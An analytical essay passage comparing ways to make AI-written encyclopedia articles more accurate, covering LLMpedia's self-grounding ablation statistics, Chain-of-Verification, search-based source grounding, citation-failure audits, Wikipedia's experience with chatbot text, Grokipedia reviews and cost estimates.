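Chain-of-Verification, published by Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta in 2023, works in the opposite order. The model writes a draft, then a list of questions to check its facts. It answers the questions separately, without seeing the draft in the best versions, and uses the answers to revise the draft. For a draft about the Ostrey Valley School, one question might be "When was the Ostrey Valley School founded?" The model would then compare its answer with the year in the draft.

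Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on biographies by Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. The FActScore, or share of facts that Wikipedia supported, rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. They also found that checking can work without outside information because the model can correctly state many of the facts it gets wrong in lists when asked about them directly. Only about 17% of its answers were right when it listed people who fitted a description, such as politicians born in a given city, but it was right about 70% of the time when asked where a particular person was born.

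### The circularity objection

An obvious objection to self-grounding is that it checks nothing. "Grounding" usually means tying a text to something outside the model, such as a document, but self-grounding ties the article to notes by the same model. A claim doesn't become true because the model wrote it down earlier. If the sheet and the article both give 1904, their agreement is no evidence about when the school opened.

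That is correct, so nobody should present a fact sheet as a source or cite it in an article. But self-grounding could still make articles more accurate. The birthplace results show that a model can hold a correct belief and yet write something false. A method that gets more of the correct beliefs into the text, or keeps out more of the doubtful ones, will reduce errors without adding information.

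Self-grounding can't help when the model's belief is wrong. Suppose a county history wrongly dates the school to 1904, and the model learned the year from a text that copied it. The model may then be quite confident, and 1904 goes onto the sheet with a score of 0.82. The date can then appear in the opening, the information box and the history section, and the model may add a sentence about the school's centenary in 2004. These mistaken claims all come from one mistaken pair and are consistent with each other.

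Chain-of-Verification has a somewhat better chance of catching an error because the model answers its questions without copying from the draft. If the year was a guess, the model may answer 1904 once and 1898 the next time, which signals a possible error. One could check fact sheets similarly by generating several and keeping only the pairs that recur. LLMpedia instead generates each article once, with settings that make the model choose its most likely wording. Saeed and Razniewski mention repeated sampling as a way to recover more facts from the model but rule it out as too expensive at their scale. Even repeated sampling wouldn't expose the error from the county history, since a model that has learned the wrong year will keep giving it.

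Saeed and Razniewski compared the self-grounded articles with full Wikipedia pages, as they did the other articles. The objection would be fatal if they had instead judged the articles by their agreement with the fact sheet, which draws only on the model's own memory.

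## What the self-grounding experiment found

Saeed and Razniewski tested self-grounding in an ablation, which means switching parts of a system on and off to see what each contributes. In every comparison, the self-grounded articles had a larger share of supported claims and smaller shares of refuted and unverifiable ones. The fall in unverifiable claims is probably too large to be due to chance. The evidence for a fall in refuted claims is weaker, partly because the judge seems to have counted some omissions as contradictions.

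### The eight combinations

The experiment used only GPT-5-mini and varied three settings. Self-grounding was on or off. The prompt was either the baseline or the calibrated version, which adds a confidence score to each link. The reasoning budget, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, was minimal or low. For each of the eight combinations, the model wrote 5,000 articles, and the judge checked a random sample of 500 against full Wikipedia pages.

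| Prompt | Reasoning | Self-grounding | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Minimal | Off | 89.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 94.7% |
| Baseline | Minimal | On | 93.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 96.2% |
| Calibrated | Minimal | Off | 89.7% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 94.5% |
| Calibrated | Minimal | On | 93.7% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 96.3% |
| Baseline | Low | Off | 84.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 90.7% |
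| Baseline | Low | On | 89.3% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 93.9% |
| Calibrated | Low | Off | 85.4% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 92.1% |
| Calibrated | Low | On | 92.2% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 95.3% |

The top row is the combination Saeed and Razniewski used for the million-article encyclopedia. Subtracting each "on" row from the "off" row above it gives the effect of self-grounding with everything else unchanged.

| Prompt and reasoning | Fall in unverifiable share | Fall in refuted share |
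|---|---|---|
| Baseline, minimal | 2.6 points (43%) | 0.9 points (20%) |
| Calibrated, minimal | 2.9 points (50%) | 1.1 points (24%) |
| Baseline, low | 2.1 points (29%) | 2.7 points (33%) |
| Calibrated, low | 4.1 points (53%) | 2.7 points (39%) |

Averaged over the four settings, self-grounding cut the share of unverifiable claims from 6.7% to 3.8%, a 44% drop, and the share of refuted claims from 6.1% to 4.2%, a 31% drop. With the baseline prompt and minimal reasoning, it cut unverifiable claims from about 300 to 170 and refuted claims from about 225 to 180, assuming each of the 500 articles yielded ten claims.

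Saeed and Razniewski conclude that self-grounding mainly reduces unverifiable claims and does not sharply lower the share of refuted claims. This fits the results with minimal reasoning well. With low reasoning, however, the refuted share fell by 2.7 points under both prompts, and under the baseline prompt it fell more than the unverifiable share did.

The researchers still left self-grounding out of the large runs because it adds about $850 per million articles and complicates the system. The later version compares the best combination with the one they chose and describes the benefit as only 1.6 points of precision. But precision leaves out unverifiable claims, where self-grounding had its largest average effect. In the same comparison, the supported share is 4.2 points higher for the best combination.

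The calibrated prompt made much less difference. With minimal reasoning and no self-grounding, it left the refuted share unchanged and lowered the unverifiable share by 0.2 points. One would expect this from a prompt that scores links rather than facts. But with low reasoning, it raised precision by 1.4 points whether self-grounding was on or off.

### The reasoning budget

Raising the reasoning budget from minimal to low reduced precision. Without self-grounding, precision fell by 4.0 points with the baseline prompt and 2.4 with the calibrated one. With self-grounding, it fell by 2.3 and 1.0 points, respectively. On average, the larger budget added 2.3 points to the refuted share, slightly more than self-grounding removed.

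Extra reasoning could cancel out the benefit of self-grounding. With the baseline prompt, self-grounded articles written with low reasoning had almost the same supported share as ordinary articles written with minimal reasoning (89.3% versus 89.5%) and a higher refuted share (5.5% versus 4.5%).

The unverifiable share rose by only 1.4 points on average, less than the refuted share. Saeed and Razniewski suggest that the cause is speculative detail, but one might expect that to produce mostly unverifiable claims. Their explanation could still be right if the judge treated details missing from a long Wikipedia page as contradictions. Counting the names and dates in the articles would test the explanation more directly, but Saeed and Razniewski report no such count.

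Self-grounding roughly halved the damage from the larger budget, possibly because a model that has already settled the main facts has less room to speculate about them. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, and it doesn't show what happens at budgets above low.

### How much could be chance

Neither version of the paper gives error bars for these results. Treating the 5,000 claims in each sample as independent would make the results look too certain, because errors cluster within articles. An article that confuses two people may have five refuted claims, while most articles have none. The uncertainty therefore depends on how much the shares vary between articles.

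Saeed and Razniewski don't report that variation for the ablation, but the first version gives it for GPT-5-mini's articles on the 1,000 most-edited titles. There, the standard deviation was 15.6 percentage points for the unverifiable share and 18.0 for the refuted share. If $s$ is the standard deviation and each sample has $n$ articles, the standard error of the difference between two independent samples is

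$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{s^2}{n}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With 500 articles per sample, this gives about 1.0 point for unverifiable claims and 1.1 for refuted ones. The table shows the resulting 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means self-grounding could have increased the share.

| Prompt and reasoning | Fall in unverifiable share, points | Fall in refuted share, points |
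|---|---|---|
| Baseline, minimal | 0.7 to 4.5 | −1.3 to 3.1 |
| Calibrated, minimal | 1.0 to 4.8 | −1.1 to 3.3 |
| Baseline, low | 0.2 to 4.0 | 0.5 to 4.9 |
| Calibrated, low | 2.2 to 6.0 | 0.5 to 4.9 |

The fall in unverifiable claims is distinguishable from zero in every row, though only barely with the baseline prompt and low reasoning. The fall in refuted claims is distinguishable from zero only with low reasoning. The two minimal-reasoning comparisons combined show an average fall of 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.6 to 2.6, which includes zero. It is therefore uncertain whether self-grounding would have reduced the refuted share at the setting used for the encyclopedia. An 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.9 points would require about 6,300 articles per combination, more than the model wrote.

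These intervals are rough because the standard deviations come from other articles. Both shares were higher on the most-edited titles than in most of the ablation, and shares close to zero usually vary less, so the true intervals may be narrower. They could also be wider, because the audit normally counts only subjects with a Wikipedia page. If about 12% of the 500 subjects had none, the standard errors would be about 7% larger.

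The intervals would also shrink if both samples covered the same subjects, because a difficult subject would be difficult in both. If the refuted shares of two articles on the same subject had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall from 1.1 to 0.8 points, but a 0.9-point drop in the refuted share would still be unconvincing.

Saeed and Razniewski describe a "fixed random sample" drawn with the same random seed, a number that makes a random selection repeatable. But the same seed picks the same subjects only from identical lists. If each run followed the links in its own articles, the lists would have differed, and self-grounding may have led the model to subjects that Wikipedia covers better.

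Differences in the articles' distance from Vannevar Bush could explain part of the effect, but probably only a small part. In the first version, the unverifiable share was 6.4% two hops from Bush and 8.8% three hops away. Even if all the self-grounded articles were at hop 2 and all the others at hop 3, the difference would be 2.4 points. A more realistic shift of a tenth of the articles between the two hops would change the share by about 0.2 points. The subjects could still differ in other ways, and with only one run per combination, the results don't show how much the figures vary between runs.

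### Results from the earlier judging

The ablation figures are the same in both versions of the paper, although nearly all the other accuracy figures changed. They fit the first version's results much better than the later version's. A run of 5,000 articles would probably reach only hop 3, since the main run had 2,403 subjects up to hop 2 and another 40,923 at hop 3. The table compares the ablation's ordinary articles with the main run at similar distances.

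| Articles | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, baseline prompt, minimal reasoning, no self-grounding | 89.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| First version, hop 2 | 88.2% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| First version, hop 3 | 84.2% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Later version, hop 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Later version, hop 3 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |

The ablation has 1.3 unverifiable claims for every refuted one, almost the same ratio as at hops 2 and 3 in the first version. In the later version, the ratio is 2 at hop 1 and 32 at hop 3. Most likely, Saeed and Razniewski never rejudged the ablation under the rule that a claim is not refuted just because a page doesn't mention it. They write in the later version that they used its verification prompt throughout, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

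The difference matters most for refuted claims. When the most-edited titles were judged again, the refuted share fell to about a tenth of its earlier level. If the ablation's refuted shares shrank by the same proportion, self-grounding with the baseline prompt and minimal reasoning would lower the share from about 0.43% to 0.34%. A sample of 500 articles is too small to detect that drop reliably.

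Most of the claims that the judge called refuted may therefore be claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention. If so, the falls in the refuted and unverifiable shares are largely the same effect, a drop in claims that Wikipedia doesn't confirm. Adding the two shares together avoids having to decide which claims belong in which. With the baseline prompt and minimal reasoning, the total fell by a third, from 10.5% to 7.0%. The average across the four settings fell by 37%, from 12.7% to 8.0%.

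This total depends less on how the judge treats omissions, although judging the claims again could also change which ones it accepts as supported. Its fall is also statistically clearer than the fall in refuted claims. In the first version's test on the most-edited titles, the supported share had a standard deviation of 24.6 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference between two samples. The 3.5-point fall therefore has an interval of 0.5 to 6.5 points, and the intervals for the other three settings also exclude zero.

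A smaller total does not mean an equal gain in truth, since some unsupported claims are true. Suppose that all the supported claims are true, and let $q$ be the fraction of unsupported claims that are true. If $q$ is the same with and without self-grounding, the gain in the share of true claims is

$$(93.0 + 7.0q) - (89.5 + 10.5q) = 3.5(1 - q) \text{ percentage points}.$$

If half of the unsupported claims are true, the gain in accuracy is about 1.8 points. But self-grounding could also change $q$, the share of unsupported claims that are true. A model that drops obscure facts because it is less sure of them will lose some true ones. If $q$ fell from 50% to 25%, the self-grounded articles would be no more accurate overall, despite having fewer unsupported claims.

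### Vaguer articles could give the same result

Self-grounding could also improve these figures by making articles less specific. Suppose an ordinary article states that Edith Marlow became head of the Ostrey Valley School in 1921, after teaching in Leeds. A self-grounded article might state only that she was head in the 1920s. If the evidence page confirms the decade but doesn't mention the year or her earlier career, the first article has two unverifiable claims and the second has one supported claim. The second article scores better, although it gives the reader less detail and the model had no more information about her.

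An article's supported share can also rise because it includes fewer facts. An article with 36 supported facts out of 40 has a supported share of 90%. A shorter article with 19 out of 20 scores 95%, though it contains 17 fewer supported facts. LLMpedia's judge would not detect this difference in the number of supported facts, because it checks at most ten claims per article.

Saeed and Razniewski don't report how long the articles in the ablation were, how many claims they contained, or how specific those claims were. In their companion paper, they acknowledge that their measures don't cover omissions and that an article with high precision can still be incomplete.

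Chain-of-Verification, a method in which a model checks its own draft, shows that omitting claims can remove many unsupported facts while losing few supported ones. In Meta's test on biographies, multiplying the average number of facts by the supported share gives roughly 9.3 supported facts per biography before checking and 8.8 after. Unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

Self-grounding might work equally well, but it could also remove more of the supported facts. The articles probably all had the same target length, which would limit how much shorter the self-grounded ones became but would not stop the model from filling the space with general statements. The judge could tell these possibilities apart only by checking every claim in each article and counting the supported ones. A score like VeriScore's, which also rewards the number of supported claims, would then penalize an article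 that gained accuracy only by leaving out facts.

The judge skips hedged sentences, so more hedging would also improve the figures without removing any doubtful claims. The judge may take most of its ten claims from an article's opening, which is the part most likely to follow the fact sheet's summary. The results would then be weak evidence about the later sections, where the model has to add more detail.

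### Subjects and models outside the experiment

The experiment covered subjects easier than most in LLMpedia. In a random sample from the encyclopedia's first version, 15.5% of claims were unverifiable and 9.8% were refuted, compared with 6.0% and 4.5% in the experiment with the same prompt and reasoning budget. The experiment probably went no further than three hops from Vannevar Bush, and only about 6% of the first version's subjects are that close.

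The benefit for obscure subjects depends on why self-grounding works. If it cuts unverifiable claims by 43% on every subject, their share in the random sample would fall from 15.5% to 8.8%. If it instead removes 2.6 percentage points on every subject, the share would fall only to 12.9%. The true effect could lie outside that range, depending on how many obscure facts the model has stored but fails to recall while writing.

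Saeed and Razniewski also did not test self-grounding on DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B. It might help Llama more, because a larger share of Llama's claims is unsupported. But the experiment doesn't show whether Llama's confidence scores are good enough for a fact sheet to work.

No other research group appears to have repeated the experiment. The companion paper, from September 2026, reports no new self-grounding run. LLMpedia's website lists 31 collections of articles, including the large runs and the topic runs, but none is labeled self-grounded. LLMpedia's public audit covers only the main GPT-5-mini run. Readers therefore can't use these pages to compare the length and detail of self-grounded and ordinary articles, or how their claims are rated under the later judging rule.

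## Grounding articles in outside sources

Self-grounding can't supply facts that the model never learned. In source grounding, the model writes from outside documents, usually web pages it finds by searching. It can then report such facts and cite a page that readers can open for each one. Recent audits suggest that the cited pages usually exist but often don't contain the claims they are cited for.

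### From search to cited article

STORM, a 2024 system by Shao and colleagues, illustrates the basic steps. It first looks up Wikipedia articles on similar subjects and uses their headings to choose several points of view on the new subject. For a village school, these might be a local historian's and a school inspector's. The language model then simulates a conversation in which a writer asks questions from each point of view and an expert answers them from web searches. Each answer can prompt another question. A filter removes sites that Wikipedia's guidelines treat as unreliable.

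STORM drafts an outline from the model's memory and revises it using the answers. For each section, it selects the collected pages that best match the headings, and the model writes from those pages and cites them. Because the sections are written separately, STORM then removes repetition from the whole article.

A fact can get lost at any of these steps. The search may not return the newspaper page that dates the school to 1911. If it does, the program may not select that page for the history section. Even with the page in its input, the model may write "1904" based on its training and cite the newspaper for it.

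*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes STORM as a direct forerunner of commercial "deep research" agents, which plan a search in several steps and write a long report with citations. Nvidia's AI-Q, a current open-source example, divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own job. The agent that writes a sentence may therefore be working from another agent's notes rather than the source page. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) samples about 200 sentences from each agent in AI-Q and two similar systems, over 20 research tasks, to find which agent introduces the unsupported claims and bad citations.

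Grokipedia starts from existing articles. Musk said his team told the model Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles, research the rest of the internet, and "add, modify and delete" (Tuquero, 2025, *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, PolitiFact).

### What sources can add

If the model has learned the county history's wrong date of 1904 for the Ostrey Valley School, self-grounding will repeat it. A search might find the newspaper page, giving the model a second date and a reason to report the conflict. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and point out contradictions between sources.

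If the search finds only the county history, the article will have the wrong year, just as a self-grounded article would. But readers can see from the citation where the year came from, and someone who knows the newspaper can see which source to question. A search can also reveal that a subject may not exist. If it finds nothing about a school, a program designed to be cautious could skip the article.

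Outside sources help least on subjects where the model's memory is also weakest. In the random sample from LLMpedia's later version, 122 of the 1,000 subjects had neither a Wikipedia page nor usable web evidence. The audit's rules on sources are strict, so a search with looser rules would find pages for some of these subjects. But a system designed to produce a full-length article on every subject would still have to write much of the text from memory.

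Even with good pages to write from, a model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite the most relevant page it has. The result looks exactly like a sentence taken from that page.

### How citations fail

Each row of this table starts from the same sentence, "The school dates from 1904."

| Failure | What the article cites | What a reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | Nothing | Nothing to open |
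| Unsupportive citation | The directory | An address and a list of evening classes, but no date |
| Wrong source | The county history | The year 1904, although the school opened in 1911 |

Some citation failures are harder to detect than others. A program can flag an uncited sentence without understanding it. To find a citation that doesn't support its sentence, someone has to read the cited page, unless the page doesn't exist and the link fails. An error in the source itself is the hardest to catch because the article matches the cited page, so someone has to check the claim against another source.

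*DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing AI answers with citations, has two measures that cover part of this. Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if sentence $i$ cites source $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $F_{ij}$ be 1 if source $j$ supports sentence $i$. Then

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}}.$$

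In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, and four of them lead to a source that supports the sentence, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There were ten possible pairings of a sentence with a source that supports it, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Low thoroughness isn't always a fault, because if three pages give a school's founding year, one citation is enough for most readers.

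Neither formula counts a sentence that has no citation and no support in any source, so a model could write half an article from memory without citations and both scores would stay the same. LLMpedia's precision also leaves out unverifiable claims. Neither measure tests whether the sources are right.

### How often citations fail

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations that AI agents gave when answering open biomedical questions. Only about 35 (0.7%) had an invented identifier, but 15.9% of the real ones, roughly 770, led to a paper that did not support the claim. A program that only checked whether the cited papers exist would have accepted those 770 citations.

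The low rate of invention did not hold for GLM-5.1. Only 84.7% of its citations were real, compared with at least 99.6% of those from Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. The published confidence interval implies that GLM-5.1 contributed only about 150 citations, and at that rate of invention it probably accounts for around two-thirds of the invented ones. Its invented citations were mostly clinical trial registration numbers, which are arbitrary facts, like birthdays, and which it gave from memory.

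The 15.9% may be somewhat too high because the judge, also GLM-5.1, read only each paper's title and abstract, and the full text may support some of the claims.

Citation accuracy also varies between systems. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) set 100 research tasks and tested whether each cited web page supported the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research had by far the most supported citations, an average of 111 per report, but was notably less accurate than Perplexity's system.

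Those systems date from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. On DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system still scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These were the weakest parts of the reports. DRACO scores reports against detailed marking schemes, so a score of 65% doesn't mean 35% of the citations were bad.

None of these audits measures how often a supporting source is itself wrong. The rate must depend heavily on which sources a system accepts.

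### AI-written text on Wikipedia

The most relevant evidence for encyclopedias comes from Wikipedia. Wiki Education trains new editors, many of them university students, and brings in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia. Its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes what happened when participants in its programs used chatbots to write articles.

Wiki Education's staff ran 3,078 new articles, all created since 2022, through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources. Only 7% of them, or about 12 articles, had invented sources, fewer than the staff had expected. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real, relevant-looking source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, the staff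 found that nearly every cited sentence failed.

These results are far worse than the 15.9% from the biomedical audit, although one is a share of articles and the other a share of citations. One likely reason is that participants used general chatbots, some of them several years old. Wiki Education doesn't report whether the chatbots searched the web or supplied their citations from memory. If they worked from memory, the review shows what happens when a model cites sources without consulting them, and a system that writes from the pages it cites should do better.

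The review also lacks a comparison group. People misreport sources too, and Wiki Education gives no failure rate for the 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag. Still, ordinary carelessness seems unlikely to explain why nearly every cited sentence failed.

As with LLMpedia's unverifiable claims, a claim that fails this kind of check may still be true. But for Wikipedia's purposes, a citation that doesn't support its sentence may be worse than none. Without a citation, readers would know to be wary of the sentence, but a real one suggests that somebody has checked it. The staff noticed that most of the text they removed had looked acceptable at first reading.

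Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a mid-year update, reports that chatbots still frequently cite sources that don't contain the claim. When Pangram flags text in a live article, Wiki Education staff now remove it, and the participant can restore it only by quoting the source paragraph that supports each claim. In March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against adding chatbot-written text, with exceptions for translation and minor copyediting.

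Participants had much better experiences when they used AI only for research, such as spotting gaps in an article or finding reliable sources. Students in seven classes filled in a survey each time they used it this way, and 87% of the 102 responses described it as helpful. These were the students' own impressions, but they fit the other findings, which were that the models were good at finding relevant pages but poor at keeping to what the pages contained.

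### When search results mislead

More retrieved text can also make a model more likely to give a definite answer when it shouldn't. In a study of AI-written news, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o check 697 claims from false stories it had written, first from memory and then with up to five Google results per claim.

| GPT-4o's verdicts | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict, all 697 claims | 45% | 16% |
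| Wrong verdict, all 697 claims | 4.7% | 13% |
| Correct verdict, 165 true claims | 87% | 67% |
| Correct verdict, 532 false claims | 38% | 70% |

The correct verdicts in the table exclude a few that GPT-4o reached through faulty reasoning. Overall, correct verdicts rose from 49% to 69% with search, but the whole gain came from false claims. On true claims, GPT-4o did considerably worse with search results.

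The overall figure improved because the researchers had planted errors in every story, which made three-quarters of the claims false. In an encyclopedia, most claims should be true. If 90% of the claims had been true and the rates for true and false claims had stayed the same, correct verdicts would have fallen from about 82% to 67%.

Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning, and the other ten to searches that returned nothing. The experiment used GPT-4o, now an old model, to check claims against search results rather than to write from them, so it doesn't measure how accurate a source-grounded article would be. But it shows that a model can mistake a page on roughly the right topic for evidence about a particular claim, and a model that writes from search results could make the same mistake.

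### LLMpedia against Grokipedia

Saeed and Razniewski's test on 1,000 heavily edited titles also compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia, which apparently uses sources. GPT-5-mini wrote the LLMpedia articles without self-grounding, and the judge checked both encyclopedias the same way. The table gives the later version's results.

| Verdict | LLMpedia, Wikipedia evidence | Grokipedia, Wikipedia evidence | LLMpedia, web evidence | Grokipedia, web evidence |
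|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 86.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable | 13.3% | 19.1% | 23.0% | 24.9% |

In the first version, with the earlier judging, Wikipedia refuted 8.4% of LLMpedia's claims and 20.3% of Grokipedia's, and left 7.6% and 9.7% unverifiable.

With 1,000 articles on each side, the gaps found when checking claims against Wikipedia are unlikely to be due to chance. Using the spread between articles that Saeed and Razniewski report, the 95% confidence interval is 0.5 to 1.5 points for the gap in refuted claims and 3.2 to 8.4 points for the gap in unverifiable claims. When claims are checked against web evidence instead, the gap in refuted claims is the same size, but the gap in unverifiable claims shrinks from 5.8 points to 1.9, and its interval includes zero. Much of Grokipedia's excess of unverifiable claims may therefore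 be details that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

Grokipedia's wording is much closer to Wikipedia's than LLMpedia's is (similarity scores of 0.493 and 0.256, where 1 means the same distribution of words), but its claims agree with Wikipedia less often. Saeed and Razniewski call this result a "retrieval trap" and suggest that Grokipedia retrieves text and rewrites it without reliably identifying whom or what the text is about. One of its articles blends three people named Martin Schmidt. The explanation is plausible, because searching by name easily causes that kind of error, which would produce refuted claims.

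The comparison still can't show that writing from memory is more accurate than writing from sources, because the two encyclopedias differ in too many other ways. Grokipedia runs on another company's model, and xAI has not disclosed its method. Some of its articles may not be examples of source grounding. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grokipedia had copied some Wikipedia pages unchanged and rewritten others. Popular pages were more likely to be copied, while pages with many references or recent disputes were more likely to be rewritten. The most-edited titles tend to be both popular and disputed, so the mix of copied and rewritten pages in this sample is hard to guess. A copied page would score almost perfectly against Wikipedia, regardless of how accurate Grok's own writing is.

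Length is another problem. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,376 words, compared with 2,016 for LLMpedia's and 4,105 for the Wikipedia pages. Even if every Grokipedia article contained the whole Wikipedia page, about 44% of its text would be extra, and the Wikipedia page could confirm that text only by chance. Checking at most ten claims per article keeps the extra length from adding to the error count, but a longer article has more room for minor details, which are harder to confirm, and the ten claims cover a much smaller share of it.

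Grokipedia's greater length widens the difference in errors per article. If both encyclopedias make the same number of claims per hundred words, an average Grokipedia article has about eight times as many refuted claims as an LLMpedia article, but also more than three times as many supported ones. A reader could reasonably prefer LLMpedia for a short, reliable summary or Grokipedia for as much detail as possible.

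The evidence may also omit sources that Grokipedia used. If Grok found the school's founding year on the valley newspaper's .com site, LLMpedia's audit would not download that page, and the judge might mark a correctly cited claim as unverifiable. A fairer test would have one model write articles of the same length on the same subjects, with and without search, and would check the claims against both the cited pages and independent evidence. It could also include self-grounded articles. The comparison with Grokipedia includes none, so it can't be used to rank self-grounding against source grounding.

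### Grokipedia's errors and strengths

Reviews by journalists show more clearly what goes wrong in individual articles. Tuquero found each kind of citation failure in Grokipedia soon after its launch. The article on Monday was a 96% match with Wikipedia's but had dropped all 22 of its references. The article on the Canadian singer Feist was also a copy, with an added line stating that her father had died in May 2021. The source cited for that line was a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs, which could not support a claim about 2021. In the article on Adele's song "Hello", several references were Instagram videos that repeated information secondhand, and such sources may support the sentences that cite them and still be wrong.

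Tuquero picked examples and did not calculate rates. A correction in December 2025 withdrew the review's claim that Grokipedia got the order of events at the Nobel Prize ceremony wrong.

In November 2026, Bill Adair reviewed the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about himself, a subject he knows better than any source does. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700 words and 32 in Grokipedia's 5,600. Grok seems to have made up a detail in only seven of those. If he is right about the causes, the other 25 errors were not pure invention, and giving the model more sources would not necessarily prevent them.

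His count also allows a rough estimate of how many claims were true. If the article had as many facts per word as the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, its 5,600 words would contain more than 1,200 facts, and the 32 errors would be about 2.5% of them. Grokipedia's prose is much more repetitive (it explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times), but even with a quarter as many facts, about 90% would be right. This is only one article, about a man with a well-documented career. Grokipedia's other article about him confuses him with a baseball manager, and he found more errors in it than he could count.

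Adair nevertheless thinks that Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia. He credits it with finding details in obscure parts of the internet and adding context that Wikipedia often lacks. It can also balance a one-sided article. Wikipedia's article on him is accurate, but it dwells on trivial events, gives too little weight to larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. An audit that checks only an article's claims would not penalize those omissions.

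Grokipedia is active again after months without updates. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on September 30 that Grok had started rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggested edits. Readers can now see those suggestions and whether Grokipedia accepted them, although Adair found in November that its articles were often out of date.

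## What each remedy costs

Saeed and Razniewski report that self-grounding adds about 33% to the cost of generating an article, or about $850 per million articles. This implies that a million articles cost about $2,600 without self-grounding, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. At these prices, the money may matter less than the true facts an article loses when a model leaves out whatever it is unsure of.

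### The price of self-grounding

A million articles with ten audited claims each contain ten million audited claims. With the baseline prompt and minimal reasoning, self-grounding lowered the unverifiable share by 2.6 percentage points, which would be 260,000 of those claims. At a cost of $850, that is about a third of a cent per unverifiable claim removed.

This price assumes that the experiment's result would hold for the whole encyclopedia, although the experiment covered easier subjects. The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.5 points, which would put the price anywhere from 1.2 down to 0.2 cents. The price also counts only the ten claims that the judge checks. If an article has about 160 facts and the same fall applies to all of them, the price drops to about 0.02 cents. If the 0.9-point fall in refuted claims is real, avoiding each refuted claim costs about 0.9 cents.

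If half of the removed claims were true, getting rid of a false one would cost two-thirds of a cent and one true statement.

The price also limits the length of the fact sheets. OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. Saeed and Razniewski paid half that for most of their work because they submitted it in batches, which can take up to 24 hours. If their estimate uses the batch price, $850 buys at most 850 output tokens per article. The model also has to read the sheet again when it writes the outline and the article, which leaves fewer than 700 tokens for the sheet. At about 20 tokens per scored fact, that is enough for about 30 facts, so most of the facts in a full-length article probably aren't on the sheet.

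### Why the large runs left it out

Saeed and Razniewski explain their decision mainly by noting that it lowered precision, which excludes unverifiable claims, by only 1.6 points. The supported share was 4.2 points lower than in the experiment's best combination, which amounts to 420,000 of the ten million audited claims. Self-grounding accounts for 3.5 of those points and the calibrated prompt for the other 0.7. They mention the differences in both precision and supported share in the first version of the paper, but only precision in the later version's explanation.

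The stated reasons are simplicity and reproducibility, and both are reasonable. Each extra step is another place where a run can fail, and anyone repeating the work would also have to reproduce the fact sheets. Spending another $850 would have added almost a quarter to the project's total bill of about $3,500.

Their purpose, to learn how reliably a model writes long texts from memory, also matters. Most people who ask a chatbot about a subject don't have it fill in a fact sheet first, so ordinary articles are closer to what those people read.

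A publisher who wanted as few doubtful statements as possible would have less reason to make the same choice. Self-grounding a million articles costs $850, which would cover human checks of about 210 biographies at the $4 each that researchers paid in 2023.

### Searches and repeated drafts

Source grounding costs more, mainly because of search fees. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per 1,000 web searches (*Flagship models* price list), plus the model's usual input price for the text each search returned. The table shows what several additions would cost with GPT-5-mini. It assumes each search returns 8,000 tokens, the flat amount OpenAI bills for two older small models, and that the batch discount does not apply to them.

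| Addition | Extra cost per million articles |
|---|---|
| Self-grounding | $850 |
| Five fact sheets per article | Up to $4,250 |
| Four more drafts of each article | $10,400 |
| One web search per article | $12,000 |
| Ten web searches per article | $120,000 |

The search figures could be too low, because one request can trigger several searches. In *Heads up*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user warns that this can make the bill higher than expected. The figures could also be too high, because other search services charge much less. VeriScore's 23 searches per response cost less than two cents in total, under a tenth of OpenAI's price. At that rate, one search per article would cost about as much as self-grounding, but VeriScore's searches return only titles and short extracts.

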